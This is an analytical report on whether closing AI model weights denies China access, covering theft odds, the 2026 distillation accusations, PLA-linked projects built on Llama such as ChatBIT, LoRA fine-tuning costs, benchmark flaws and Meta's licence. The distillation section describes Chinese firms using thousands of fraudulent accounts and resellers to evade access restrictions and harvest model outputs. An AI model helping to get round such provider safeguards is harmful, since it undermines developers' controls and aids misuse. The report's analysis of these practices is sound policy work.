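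A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model is useful for 12 months before better ones replace it, and that China has a 60% chance of stealing it, six months after its completion. If the theft succeeds, China has the model for the remaining six months. The expected access is

0.6 × (12 − 6) = 3.6 months,

compared with 12 months if the developer releases the weights. In this example closing the model removes 70% of China's access, even though China probably steals it. The numbers are only illustrative, so the table varies them.

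| Chance of theft | Delay before theft | Expected access to a closed model | Share of access under release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 1.2 months | 10% |
| 60% | 6 months | 3.6 months | 30% |
| 60% | None | 7.2 months | 60% |
| 90% | 1 month | 9.9 months | 83% |
| 100% | None | 12 months | 100% |

The rows without a delay are more plausible than they look. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and a spy already inside a company's network could copy each new model as soon as it is finished. However, the calculation counts only the thief's access. A Chinese intelligence agency that stole a model might be slow to share it with companies or ordinary army units, because wide use would risk exposing the operation.

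Zuckerberg argued that Chinese theft makes keeping models closed pointless. That would be true only if theft were nearly certain and nearly immediate, and if the stolen copy reached most of the Chinese users who could have downloaded an open one. Keeping models closed would also be pointless if Chinese developers already had models just as good, but that argument doesn't depend on espionage.

Zuckerberg's claim that closure would "only" do harm also depends on how much everyone else would lose, which he overstated. Startups and universities can use closed models through an API, as thousands already did in 2024. They lose the ability to alter the model, keep their data on their own machines and choose among competing hosts. These losses are real but smaller than having no access.

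A more modest version of the argument is much stronger. Closing models might deny China something but hurt American users more than the denial is worth. Weighing the two requires some estimate of how much harm China could do with the model. Zuckerberg avoided making that estimate by claiming that closing models would deny China nothing.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

By 2026 there was much more evidence that Chinese companies were benefiting from closed American models, but not by the method Zuckerberg had described. American developers accused them of distillation, which requires access to a model's answers but not its weights.

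According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China in February 2026 that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Lawfare noted that Google had reported an attack on its Gemini models involving 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the fullest account, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

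Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had gone through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and replaced each account Anthropic banned. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces good training material. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

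The alleged scale then grew. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, had used 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges since April, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Either Alibaba had greatly increased its efforts or Anthropic had got better at detecting them.

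The US government took up the accusations. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as saying that the company had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called the practice the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports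 that OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of September.

China denies the accusations. In a July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said they lacked evidence and reflected a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes borrowing in both directions, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. That isn't quite the same thing, because the Chinese developers had offered those models for others to build on.

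The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI lose sales to cheap Chinese models, and Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Anthropic's counts also depend on its judgement about who was behind each account. Still, three companies and three government agencies have made broadly similar claims, and it seems likely that large-scale distillation took place.

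How much distillation contributed to the Chinese models is much less clear, and EconoTimes points out that it can't be determined from the published figures. As a rough estimate, if Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Long coding sessions could make the true figure several times higher. Even then, distillation would supplement a company's own training and not replace it. It could still matter a great deal, because a small amount of good material late in training can considerably improve a model's reasoning and coding.

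These accusations help Zuckerberg's case in one respect, by showing that a company can close a model and still lose some of its abilities to Chinese competitors, and possibly to the Chinese military. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose tools the military had reportedly used.

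In other respects they count against him. Chinese companies would hardly have run tens of thousands of fake accounts to imitate Claude if they had already had its weights. Chinese intelligence may hold stolen weights that it doesn't share with companies, but in that case theft helps China's AI industry much less than open release would. Distillation is also more work than downloading the weights. It imitates only some of the model's abilities, and the company still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it.

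Above all, the developer of a closed model can make distillation harder. In October 2026 Anthropic reported early results in which new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Distillers may find a way around them, and Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan against distillation would deter Chinese laboratories. But Meta has no comparable way to protect an open-weight Llama, because anyone can run it on their own computers and query it without limit. On balance, the accusations show that closing a model protects it imperfectly, but they fall well short of showing that it offers no protection.

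### Short leads and wide access

The best case for Meta is that American leads would be short even if China stole nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a year after an American company trains a model, a competitor can match it with about a third of the computing. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China's overall lag at a few months. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, estimated that Kimi K3 was about 8.1 months behind the best closed models in biology, according to Transformer.

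If that is right, closing a model gains the United States several months at most. In the meantime, American researchers and small companies have to do without the weights or use Chinese ones. Zuckerberg's warning that closing models might make America lose its lead would then be more plausible than it seemed in 2024. According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, nearly 200 American startups have asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

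Wide access can also improve security. It lets outsiders find flaws in the model, and a hospital or a small ally can run the model on its own network to look for weaknesses in its own software without an American company's permission. A July 2026 industry letter, described in SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side*, argued that closed models can also be breached or misused. If an adversary steals a closed model, it has a tool that most of its potential victims cannot inspect.

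But short leads weaken the argument about theft. If a model is useful for only eight months and stealing it takes six, China gets two months of use. At a 60% chance of success, its expected access is 1.2 months, or 15% of the model's useful life, compared with 30% for a model that is useful for a year. The faster models go out of date, the larger the share of their useful life a given delay takes up, though there are fewer months of access to deny in total.

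Andrea Miotti of Control AI, who mocked Zuckerberg for answering the risk of theft by giving the technology away, also objected in TIME that attackers have an advantage over defenders. An attacker needs to "get lucky once", he said, while a defender has to succeed every time, and a virus can spread in days while a treatment takes years to deploy. He was concerned with catastrophic misuse, but the same reasoning applies to guarding weights. There it partly supports Zuckerberg, because a company that must stop every attempted theft will probably fail eventually. Miotti's point is much stronger as a case for delay. If only the developer can run a dangerous model for a few months, others have time to fix software or prepare medical countermeasures before everyone has it.

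Zuckerberg argued in the letter that governments and large institutions, with more computing power, could use the same models to keep smaller offenders in check. This might work against criminals, but China also has a lot of computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to strengthen their hold on power. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, also thought that cyberattacks and disinformation would do the most damage in countries with new institutions and little money. Those countries would get the weights on the same day as everyone else, but many of them lack the computers and specialists to build a working defence with them.

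## What PLA-linked researchers built with Llama

The Chinese military's work with Llama became widely known on 1 November 2024. Pomfret and Pang, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers tied to the PLA had turned a Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. On the same day the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published a longer and more technical account, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), which covered ChatBIT and several other projects. Both reports relied on the researchers' own papers, which were published in Chinese, mostly in journals.

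The papers describe a radar-jamming simulation, simulated troops for military exercises, police software, and ChatBIT. Only ChatBIT had authors from the PLA's research institutes. The jamming simulation and the simulated troops came from state-owned arms makers, and the police software had no obvious connection to the PLA.

### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented ChatBIT in seven pages of *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of the six authors, including the lead author, Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials presumably gave the model its name. The institute is one of seven Chinese universities with especially close ties to the defence industry. A fourth author worked at Minzu University, also in Beijing. The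 other two worked at AMS, Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The only funding the article acknowledges is a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation. Military-civil fusion is meant to produce mixed teams like this one, and the team's makeup makes ChatBIT at least as much a university project as an army one.

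Reuters dated the article to June 2024 and Jamestown to March. It appeared in the journal's third issue of the year, and its digital identifier includes "2024.03", which is easy to mistake for March 2024. The journal seems to come out every two months, so the third issue would be June's.

The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports, technical journals and social media. There is far more of this material than analysts can read, so a program that answers questions about it would be useful. But language models hallucinate, producing false statements that sound plausible, and Zhang and colleagues considered existing models too unreliable to use directly in this work.

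The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on a military dataset, which they made from about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. Cheung lists classified documents among the materials that Chinese researchers have used to adapt Llama, but the footnote cites an article on policing.

Fine-tuning does not reliably prevent hallucination, because the model still answers from memory. A more common way to get reliable answers about foreign weapons is to have a program search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages along with the question, so that an analyst can check the answer against them. ChatBIT, as its authors summarise it, has no search step.

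### How to retrain a large model cheaply

The ChatBIT team probably used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, because Cheung cites the ChatBIT article when describing the method. Microsoft researchers published LoRA in 2021, and it soon became the usual way to fine-tune a large model on a small budget.

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, many of these matrices have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, so each holds 26.2 million weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original matrix W as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

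new W = W + B × A.

At a rank of 8, B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Each contains 40,960 numbers, so training adjusts 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% of the 26.2 million that full fine-tuning would adjust.

The product of B and A is again a full 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, so every weight in W can change. The weights can't change independently, though, because each row of the correction is a mixture of the same eight rows. The method works if a new task needs only fairly simple adjustments to what the model already does. Changes to vocabulary, tone and the form of an answer are often that simple. The method is less reliable for teaching a model many new facts, which is what an intelligence service would want.

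The model has 40 layers. If a team corrects two matrices in each, a common choice, it trains 40 × 2 × 81,920 numbers, or about 6.6 million. This is 0.05% of the model, and the result fits in a 13-megabyte file. The main saving is in memory. Full fine-tuning typically needs about 16 bytes for each weight, because the computer has to track how it is changing each one. For 13 billion weights, that is 208 gigabytes, more than two of the largest Nvidia chips of 2023 could hold. With low-rank adaptation, the original weights take up 26 gigabytes and the rest needs little memory, so one such chip is enough.

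Pomfret and Pang couldn't confirm how much computing power the team had. It needn't have been much. If the 100,000 records averaged 500 tokens, which is a guess, they came to 50 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them takes

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, could do this in about nine hours at a realistic 40% of its top speed. Meta had used about 135,000 A100-hours to train the original model. With the weights, a university laboratory could therefore have built ChatBIT in a few days on equipment it already owned.

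### What the test scores measure

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chat model that researchers at several American universities had made from Llama in March 2023. ChatBIT scored higher on all four metrics they used, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. The scores are presumably out of 100.

Researchers at IBM devised BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translation, and ROUGE followed in 2004 for grading summaries. Both count the words that a program's text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. Suppose the reference answer to a question is "The radar can detect aircraft at 400 kilometres." One model answers, "The radar can detect aircraft at 40 kilometres." Another answers, "Planes show up on it from 400 kilometres away." The first answer shares more words with the reference than the second,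 which is correct, even though the first is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Score | What it counts | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Words of the reference that appear in the answer | 88 | 25 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words that appear in the answer | 71 | 14 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of shared words in the same order, gaps allowed | 88 | 25 |
| BLEU | Sequences of one to four words in the answer that appear in the reference | 71 | 0 |

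The correct answer scores zero on BLEU because it shares no three consecutive words with the reference. An intelligence officer cares mainly about the distance, but BLEU and ROUGE count it as just one word out of eight. There is nothing military about either metric, though Cheung calls them "military-relevant benchmarks". They can't show whether an answer is true or whether a commander could use it.

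Chinese weapons designers worry about this kind of error. In a June 2026 paper, engineers at the institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter warned that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*. ChatBIT's researchers had set out to solve the same problem two years earlier, but the scores they used would barely have reflected such errors.

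The comparison also favoured ChatBIT. It had been trained on military questions and answers, and Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. If the test answers resembled ChatBIT's training records, the model would have picked up their phrasing, which would have raised its BLEU and ROUGE scores. Language probably mattered as well. Meta had trained the first LLaMA mostly on English, and Cheung reports that Chinese researchers complained about how little Chinese text had gone into Llama. If the test was in Chinese, as seems likely, Vicuna was a weak baseline. ChatBIT's lead of two or three points over it is smaller than one might expect.

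The results are also hard to compare with those of other models. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the scores depend on whether the tester splits the text into words or single characters. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues give ChatBIT's lead to four decimal places but not the scores themselves. A two-point lead over Vicuna would mean more if Vicuna scored 5 than if it scored 40.

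The team also compared individual answers. In one example that Cheung describes, they asked both models about the US Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones fully and accurately, while Vicuna's answer was wrong. In another, they asked about "combat power contribution rate", a measure used in evaluating weapons, and its relation to combat effectiveness. ChatBIT explained it in depth and Vicuna only superficially. These examples are closer to what an analyst needs than the scores are, but the team chose them, and the laboratory's own website could answer the first question. Cheung's judgement that ChatBIT "appears to be a powerful model" goes well beyond this evidence. The results make it plausible that ChatBIT was better than Vicuna at answering questions in its own field, which is what fine-tuning normally achieves.

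### The claim about GPT-4

Many readers came away with a much more impressive figure from the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*, which said ChatBIT allegedly performed at around 90% of the level of OpenAI's leading model. Pomfret and Pang had instead reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung attached the figure to Vicuna, which "allegedly achieved roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance".

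Vicuna's developers had actually said, in March 2023, that their model reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5 for most users. They had GPT-4 score the models' answers to 80 questions and described the exercise as "fun and non-scientific". On a harder test that the same group published in June 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 and Vicuna-13B scored 6.39.

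An informal comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT seems to have been misreported first as a comparison of Vicuna with GPT-4, and then as one of ChatBIT with GPT-4. The first mistake may have been in the ChatBIT article itself, since Pomfret and Pang were reporting its contents. There is no sign that anyone tested ChatBIT against GPT-4, and a lead of 2.39 BLEU points over Vicuna can't be converted into a percentage of another model's ability.

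### Which Llama the researchers used

Pomfret and Pang wrote that the team had used "the Llama 2 13B large language model" that Meta released in February 2023. Llama 2 did not exist then, and the February release was the first LLaMA, which also came in a 13-billion-parameter version.

Reuters appears to have noticed the problem and revised its story, because copies of it differ. The Japan Times (2024) carried a version that refers to "an earlier Llama 2 13B" model and gives no release date. The sentence breaks off in the middle, possibly because of an edit. The copies in Profit, a Pakistani business magazine, and OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* also omit the "2", leaving "an earlier Llama 13B". The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* also named Llama-13B. But the first wording had already spread. TechRadar's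 *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* gave the base model as Llama 2 13B, and so did Acen (2025) in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a commentary for a Singapore research institute eight months later.

Jamestown's account is also inconsistent about which version of Llama was the base. Cheung describes it as a 13B model "which is based on Llama 2", then says that Meta introduced it in its February 2023 paper and trained it on one trillion tokens. Those details belong to the first LLaMA, and Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens.

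Zhang and colleagues almost certainly built ChatBIT on the first LLaMA rather than Llama 2. The abstract of their original Chinese article names the base model as "LLaMA-13B", with no 2. The capital letters alone would prove little, since many authors kept using the old spelling for Llama 2, but the choice of comparison model also suggests the first LLaMA. The first Vicuna-13B was a fine-tuned LLaMA-13B too, so comparing it with ChatBIT isolates the effect of the military training data.

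The ChatBIT team most likely used a copy of Llama from the March 2023 leak, though its university members may have applied to Meta for access. ChatBIT is therefore a poor example of what the PLA gained when Meta opened Llama to almost everyone that July. The arms makers' projects are better examples because they used Llama 2.

### Radar jamming

In October 2024 the *Journal of Detection & Control* published a study by Peng Haojie and three co-authors on how a fighter aircraft can protect itself by jamming enemy radar. Pomfret and Pang mention two researchers from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds most of China's military aircraft. The others may have come from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* names as a partner in what appears to be the same study.

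The system combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A scoring rule written by the researchers gives the program points, called reward, for its actions, and it gradually shifts towards those that earn more. This can take a very long time if the program starts by acting at random. According to Cheung, Llama handled strategy and chose the settings for disrupting enemy radar, while the reinforcement-learning program adjusted the aircraft's tactics from moment to moment. The researchers also appear to have trained Llama on pairs of better and worse answers to teach it to prefer the better ones.

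In one simulation the combination raised the reward by about 25–31%, which Cheung explains as more successful jamming and fewer wasted actions. The result shows that adding Llama helped the program score higher under the researchers' own rule, against a simulated enemy radar. It doesn't mean that an aircraft would survive 25–31% more often, because the percentage depends on how the researchers set up the scoring. Suppose the average reward rises from 100 to 130, a gain of 30%. If the rule also gave 100 points for completing the flight, the same behaviour would score 200 before and 230 after, a gain of 15%.

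Accounts based on the South China Morning Post's coverage are more dramatic. According to The Decoder, the system outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and skilled human operators, and could change its approach up to ten times a second. The EurAsian Times' *China's J-20 Mighty Dragon's Designer Unveils "ChatGPT Military"* called it the first publicly disclosed case of language models "being directly integrated into weapons systems", but also reported that the researchers described their work as experimental. Neither article mentions Llama.

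The two descriptions of the system differ on Llama's role. In Cheung's account, Llama sets the strategy and the reinforcement-learning program reacts quickly. In The Decoder's account, the reinforcement-learning program first turns sensor data into words, then Llama makes the decisions, and software translates them into commands for the jammer. Cheung's version is easier to reconcile with the speed of ten decisions a second. A language model has to read all its weights to produce each token. A 13-billion-parameter Llama has 26 gigabytes of weights, which an A100 takes about 13 milliseconds to read. That leaves time for seven or eight tokens per decision, which might be enough for a short command but not for any reasoning. An aircraft would probably carry a weaker chip, which would produce fewer.

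The study's title suggests an even more modest role for Llama. Cheung translates it as the optimisation of jamming "strategy training" driven by large language models, and Pomfret and Pang quote a similar phrase. Llama may have served mainly to guide the smaller program while it learned, which would be a sensible use of a language model. In that case, the aircraft wouldn't need to carry Llama at all.

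### Simulated troops and police work

China North Industries Group, or NORINCO, makes tanks, artillery and ammunition and is under US sanctions. In August 2024, three researchers at one of its institutes presented a paper at a systems engineering conference on using language models for computer-generated forces. These are the soldiers and vehicles that software controls in a military simulation, so that a unit can train without needing hundreds of people to play the enemy. They usually follow fixed rules, and trainees who learn the rules can beat them without learning much about fighting.

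The NORINCO team proposed that a language model could make them less predictable. As Cheung describes it, the model would take in information about the terrain and the enemy, choose a course of action that suited the mission, and write varied scripts for the individual units. The paper includes a diagram of a training loop for Llama 2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, which takes up 140 gigabytes and so needs at least two large data-centre chips to run. The researchers also discussed training the model on human feedback to make its behaviour more lifelike.

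Cheung reports that this work could create realistic simulations and so potentially improve PLA training, but gives no measured results. It would be a fairly undemanding use of Llama. A foolish decision by a simulated tank commander makes the exercise worse but kills nobody, so hallucination matters much less than in intelligence work.

The evidence from policing is even more limited. Pomfret and Pang mention a June 2024 paper about using Llama for "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and help the police make decisions. This is probably an article that Cheung also cites, by Xu Weijun and two co-authors in the trade journal *China Security and Protection*. In Cheung's summary, a Llama-based model could extract key facts from reports and summarise and classify incidents, which would give officers more time for emergencies. It could also use social media posts, surveillance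 transcripts and crime records to predict where the police should act first.

Cheung adds that researchers were studying these techniques in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang Province on China's east coast. Cheung's source is *Challenges and Reflections on the Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Cheng and Ye, 2024), which two members of the city's police force wrote for a police college journal. The abstract doesn't mention Llama or give test results. Cheng and Ye complain that police forces often use AI only for isolated showpieces, without an overall plan, and describe their own efforts to do better by developing AI models and supporting systems. The Yueqing police were clearly interested in such models, but it is much less certain that they used Llama, and Cheung describes the benefits to officers as theoretical.

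The Yueqing paper adds almost nothing to the evidence about Llama's military use, because the police are a separate organisation from the PLA. Predictive policing in China is still a serious matter, given how the state has used surveillance against Uyghurs and dissidents.

### Whether the PLA uses any of it

Pomfret and Pang quote ChatBIT's developers as saying that, after technical refinement, they would explore its use in "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making". Cheung reports that the developers already considered it ready to answer military questions, analyse situations and support operations. Researchers commonly make such claims at the end of a paper, and these don't show that any unit had asked for or received the model.

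Pomfret and Pang found nothing in the article about whether ChatBIT had entered service, and couldn't confirm its capabilities. China's defence ministry, the institutions and the researchers didn't answer their questions. No independent test of ChatBIT seems to exist. An outside researcher would need the model's weights, or at least the team's questions and reference answers, to check even the comparison with Vicuna.

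Published papers are an imperfect guide to what an army uses. Academics need publications and have reason to make a small experiment sound important, while an army with a language model working well in a command post would probably keep quiet about it. The papers on the four projects could therefore overstate what the PLA had achieved with Llama, or the projects could be the less valuable part of a larger effort.

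Later research supports the suspicion that there was more work of this kind. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) drew on patents, purchasing records and academic papers to judge it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on generative AI models, including foreign ones. Recorded Future cautioned that its sources show what particular people and organisations in the PLA and the defence industry were doing, and don't necessarily represent official policy. That caution applies even more to the ChatBIT paper, which had six authors, only two of them at PLA institutes.

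## How Meta responded, and what its licence could enforce

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang by phone that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also said it took measures to prevent misuse. Nover wrote in *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta had taken "unspecified action against the developers", but the Reuters report mentions no action against anyone.

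Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what the ChatBIT team had achieved, calling its 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading, because those trillions are used to train a model from scratch, and the ChatBIT team started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained. Meta used 27,540 examples in the first stage of turning Llama 2 into a chatbot, according to its paper on the model. Pineau may still have been right to doubt ChatBIT, but the size of its dataset isn't a good reason to.

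Meta also said in a statement, quoted by Meyer, that "the alleged role of a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant, since China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. Calling the model outdated was fair, as Meta had released Llama 3.2 by then. "Alleged" was an odd word, because the researchers had named Llama in their own paper, and "single" was wrong, since the arms makers had used Llama 2 and ChatBIT almost certainly used its predecessor. Mobile World Live reported that Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, saw no sign that ChatBIT would be very useful to an army.

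### Llama for American and allied forces

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that the American military could use Llama. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Meta was making the models available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the companies supporting them. He named 14 partners, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril, and Amazon and Microsoft, which would host Llama on secure clouds for sensitive government data.

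Some of the uses were mundane, such as a tool Oracle was building to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Others were closer to military operations. Scale AI, in which Meta was an investor, was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meyer said this was much the same kind of work as ChatBIT, except that the Chinese researchers didn't have Meta's permission.

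Meta had probably decided on the move before the Reuters story appeared. Meyer thought a couple of days was too short to arrange so many partnerships, and Clegg's post described work already under way, such as Lockheed Martin's use of Llama in its internal AI system. The story may still have affected the timing or the wording. According to Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of the company said that its executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI and that the news about the PLA had heightened those fears. Clegg didn't mention ChatBIT, but he argued that the world would settle on an open standard for AI with or without the United States, and that China was racing to supply it.

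In November 2024 a Meta spokesperson said the company would also share Llama with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). He wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". By then Meta was also working with a US Army command on a pilot to speed up equipment repairs.

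Kaplan's main selling point was that a government can download Llama, fine-tune it on secret data and run it on its own classified network without sending anything to an AI company. The PLA gets the same benefit from a downloaded copy.

### What the ban covers

Meta's Llama 2 policy forbids military uses, listing them among activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". The same section covers anything subject to ITAR, the US arms export regulations. Users may not plan or develop such activities with Llama either, so a team can break the terms by building a prototype that soldiers never use. Users also agree not to let others use the model for a forbidden purpose. AVIC's radar-jamming study and NORINCO's simulated troops both seem to be clear breaches.

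The Llama 2 policy is less clear about police work, because it doesn't ban surveillance by name. It forbids processing sensitive personal information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws", but Chinese law gives the police wide powers to collect such information, so officers could plausibly argue that Meta's terms allowed them to run Llama on crime records.

The ban doesn't name any country, so as written it applied to the Pentagon as well as the PLA. Meta kept it when it opened Llama to American forces, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* of 2025 repeats it, adding references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons. American and allied forces therefore rely on an exception to the published policy, and in practice whether Meta permits a military use now depends mainly on which country's military it is. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta also invites government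 bodies and their partners to email it about uses that its terms prohibit, and promises to consider each request separately.

### From a breach to a remedy

Meta can act on a breach only if it finds out about it, and the FAQ confirms that it cannot watch how people use a downloaded model. The Llama 2 policy asks people to report violations, which works only if somebody outside the offending organisation knows of one. ChatBIT became known because its makers described it in a journal. Even then, about five months passed between the issue's apparent publication in June 2024 and the Reuters and Jamestown reports. A military laboratory that doesn't publish its work is very unlikely to be detected.

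Meta could easily prove the breach in ChatBIT's case because its authors named the model they used. To prove a breach by a secret project, Meta would need a copy of the adapted weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so comparing the copy with the original file would probably show where it came from, but Meta could get a copy only if the PLA handed it over or a spy stole it.

Meta could then end the user's rights and go to court. The Llama 2 licence gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes arising from it. Suing a Chinese defendant there means delivering the papers under an international convention through China's government, which may refuse if it thinks delivery would harm its sovereignty or security. AMS could also claim immunity. American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits, with exceptions for commercial activity and for states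 that have waived their immunity. Meta might argue that AMS waived its immunity by accepting the licence. The exception for commercial activity might not apply, because military research isn't obviously commercial.

If Meta won anyway, most likely because nobody appeared for the other side, the court could order AMS to delete the model, as the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires. But no American official could enter a Chinese military institute to check. Chinese courts have recognised some American commercial judgments since 2017, but they can refuse any they consider harmful to national sovereignty or security, and they would plainly see a judgment against the PLA that way.

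Damages are not a much better remedy. They normally compensate for a loss, and Meta would struggle to show one because it gives the model away. The defendant would also need assets within a court's reach. AVIC is more exposed than AMS, since it controls Cirrus, an American maker of light aircraft. But even a large payment from AVIC would not remove any copies of Llama 2 from China.

### The licence for the first LLaMA

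All this assumes that the user accepted the Llama 2 terms, but the ChatBIT team almost certainly used the first LLaMA. Montgomery cited an acceptable use policy from July 2023, by which time Meta had already released the first model under different terms. Her conclusion still holds, because the earlier *LLaMA License Agreement* also bans use for military purposes. That agreement is stricter in some respects than the licence that replaced it.

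| | First LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Non-commercial research | Research and commercial use |
| Military purposes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Surveillance | Forbidden, including research | Not forbidden by name |
| Organisations on US restricted lists | May not download or use it | Must obey trade laws |
| After a breach | Licence ends automatically | Meta may end the licence |
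| Where to sue | San Mateo County, California | California |

Under the clause on restricted lists, the Beijing Institute of Technology, which employed ChatBIT's lead author, couldn't lawfully have accepted Meta's terms, even for civilian research. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department had put the institute on its Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. The team's member at Minzu University might have applied, but Meta's licence was personal and didn't allow a researcher to sublicense the model to colleagues elsewhere, so a leaked copy remains the most likely source.

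If the team did use a leaked copy, it probably never agreed to the licence. Under the licence, using the software counts as acceptance, but American courts are reluctant to hold people to terms they had no clear chance to read. Meta would then have to rely on copyright instead of contract. American copyright law doesn't generally reach copying done abroad, so the claim would belong in a Chinese court. It also isn't certain that copyright protects weights, because American law requires a human author and a computer sets the weights automatically during training. GitHub, an American company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, had good reason to pay attention to Meta's takedown request after the leak, but AMS would have much less reason to do so.

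### "Paper tigers"

Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" that cannot hold the PLA to account, and says the release of Llama rests on trust. This is right in the case of the PLA.

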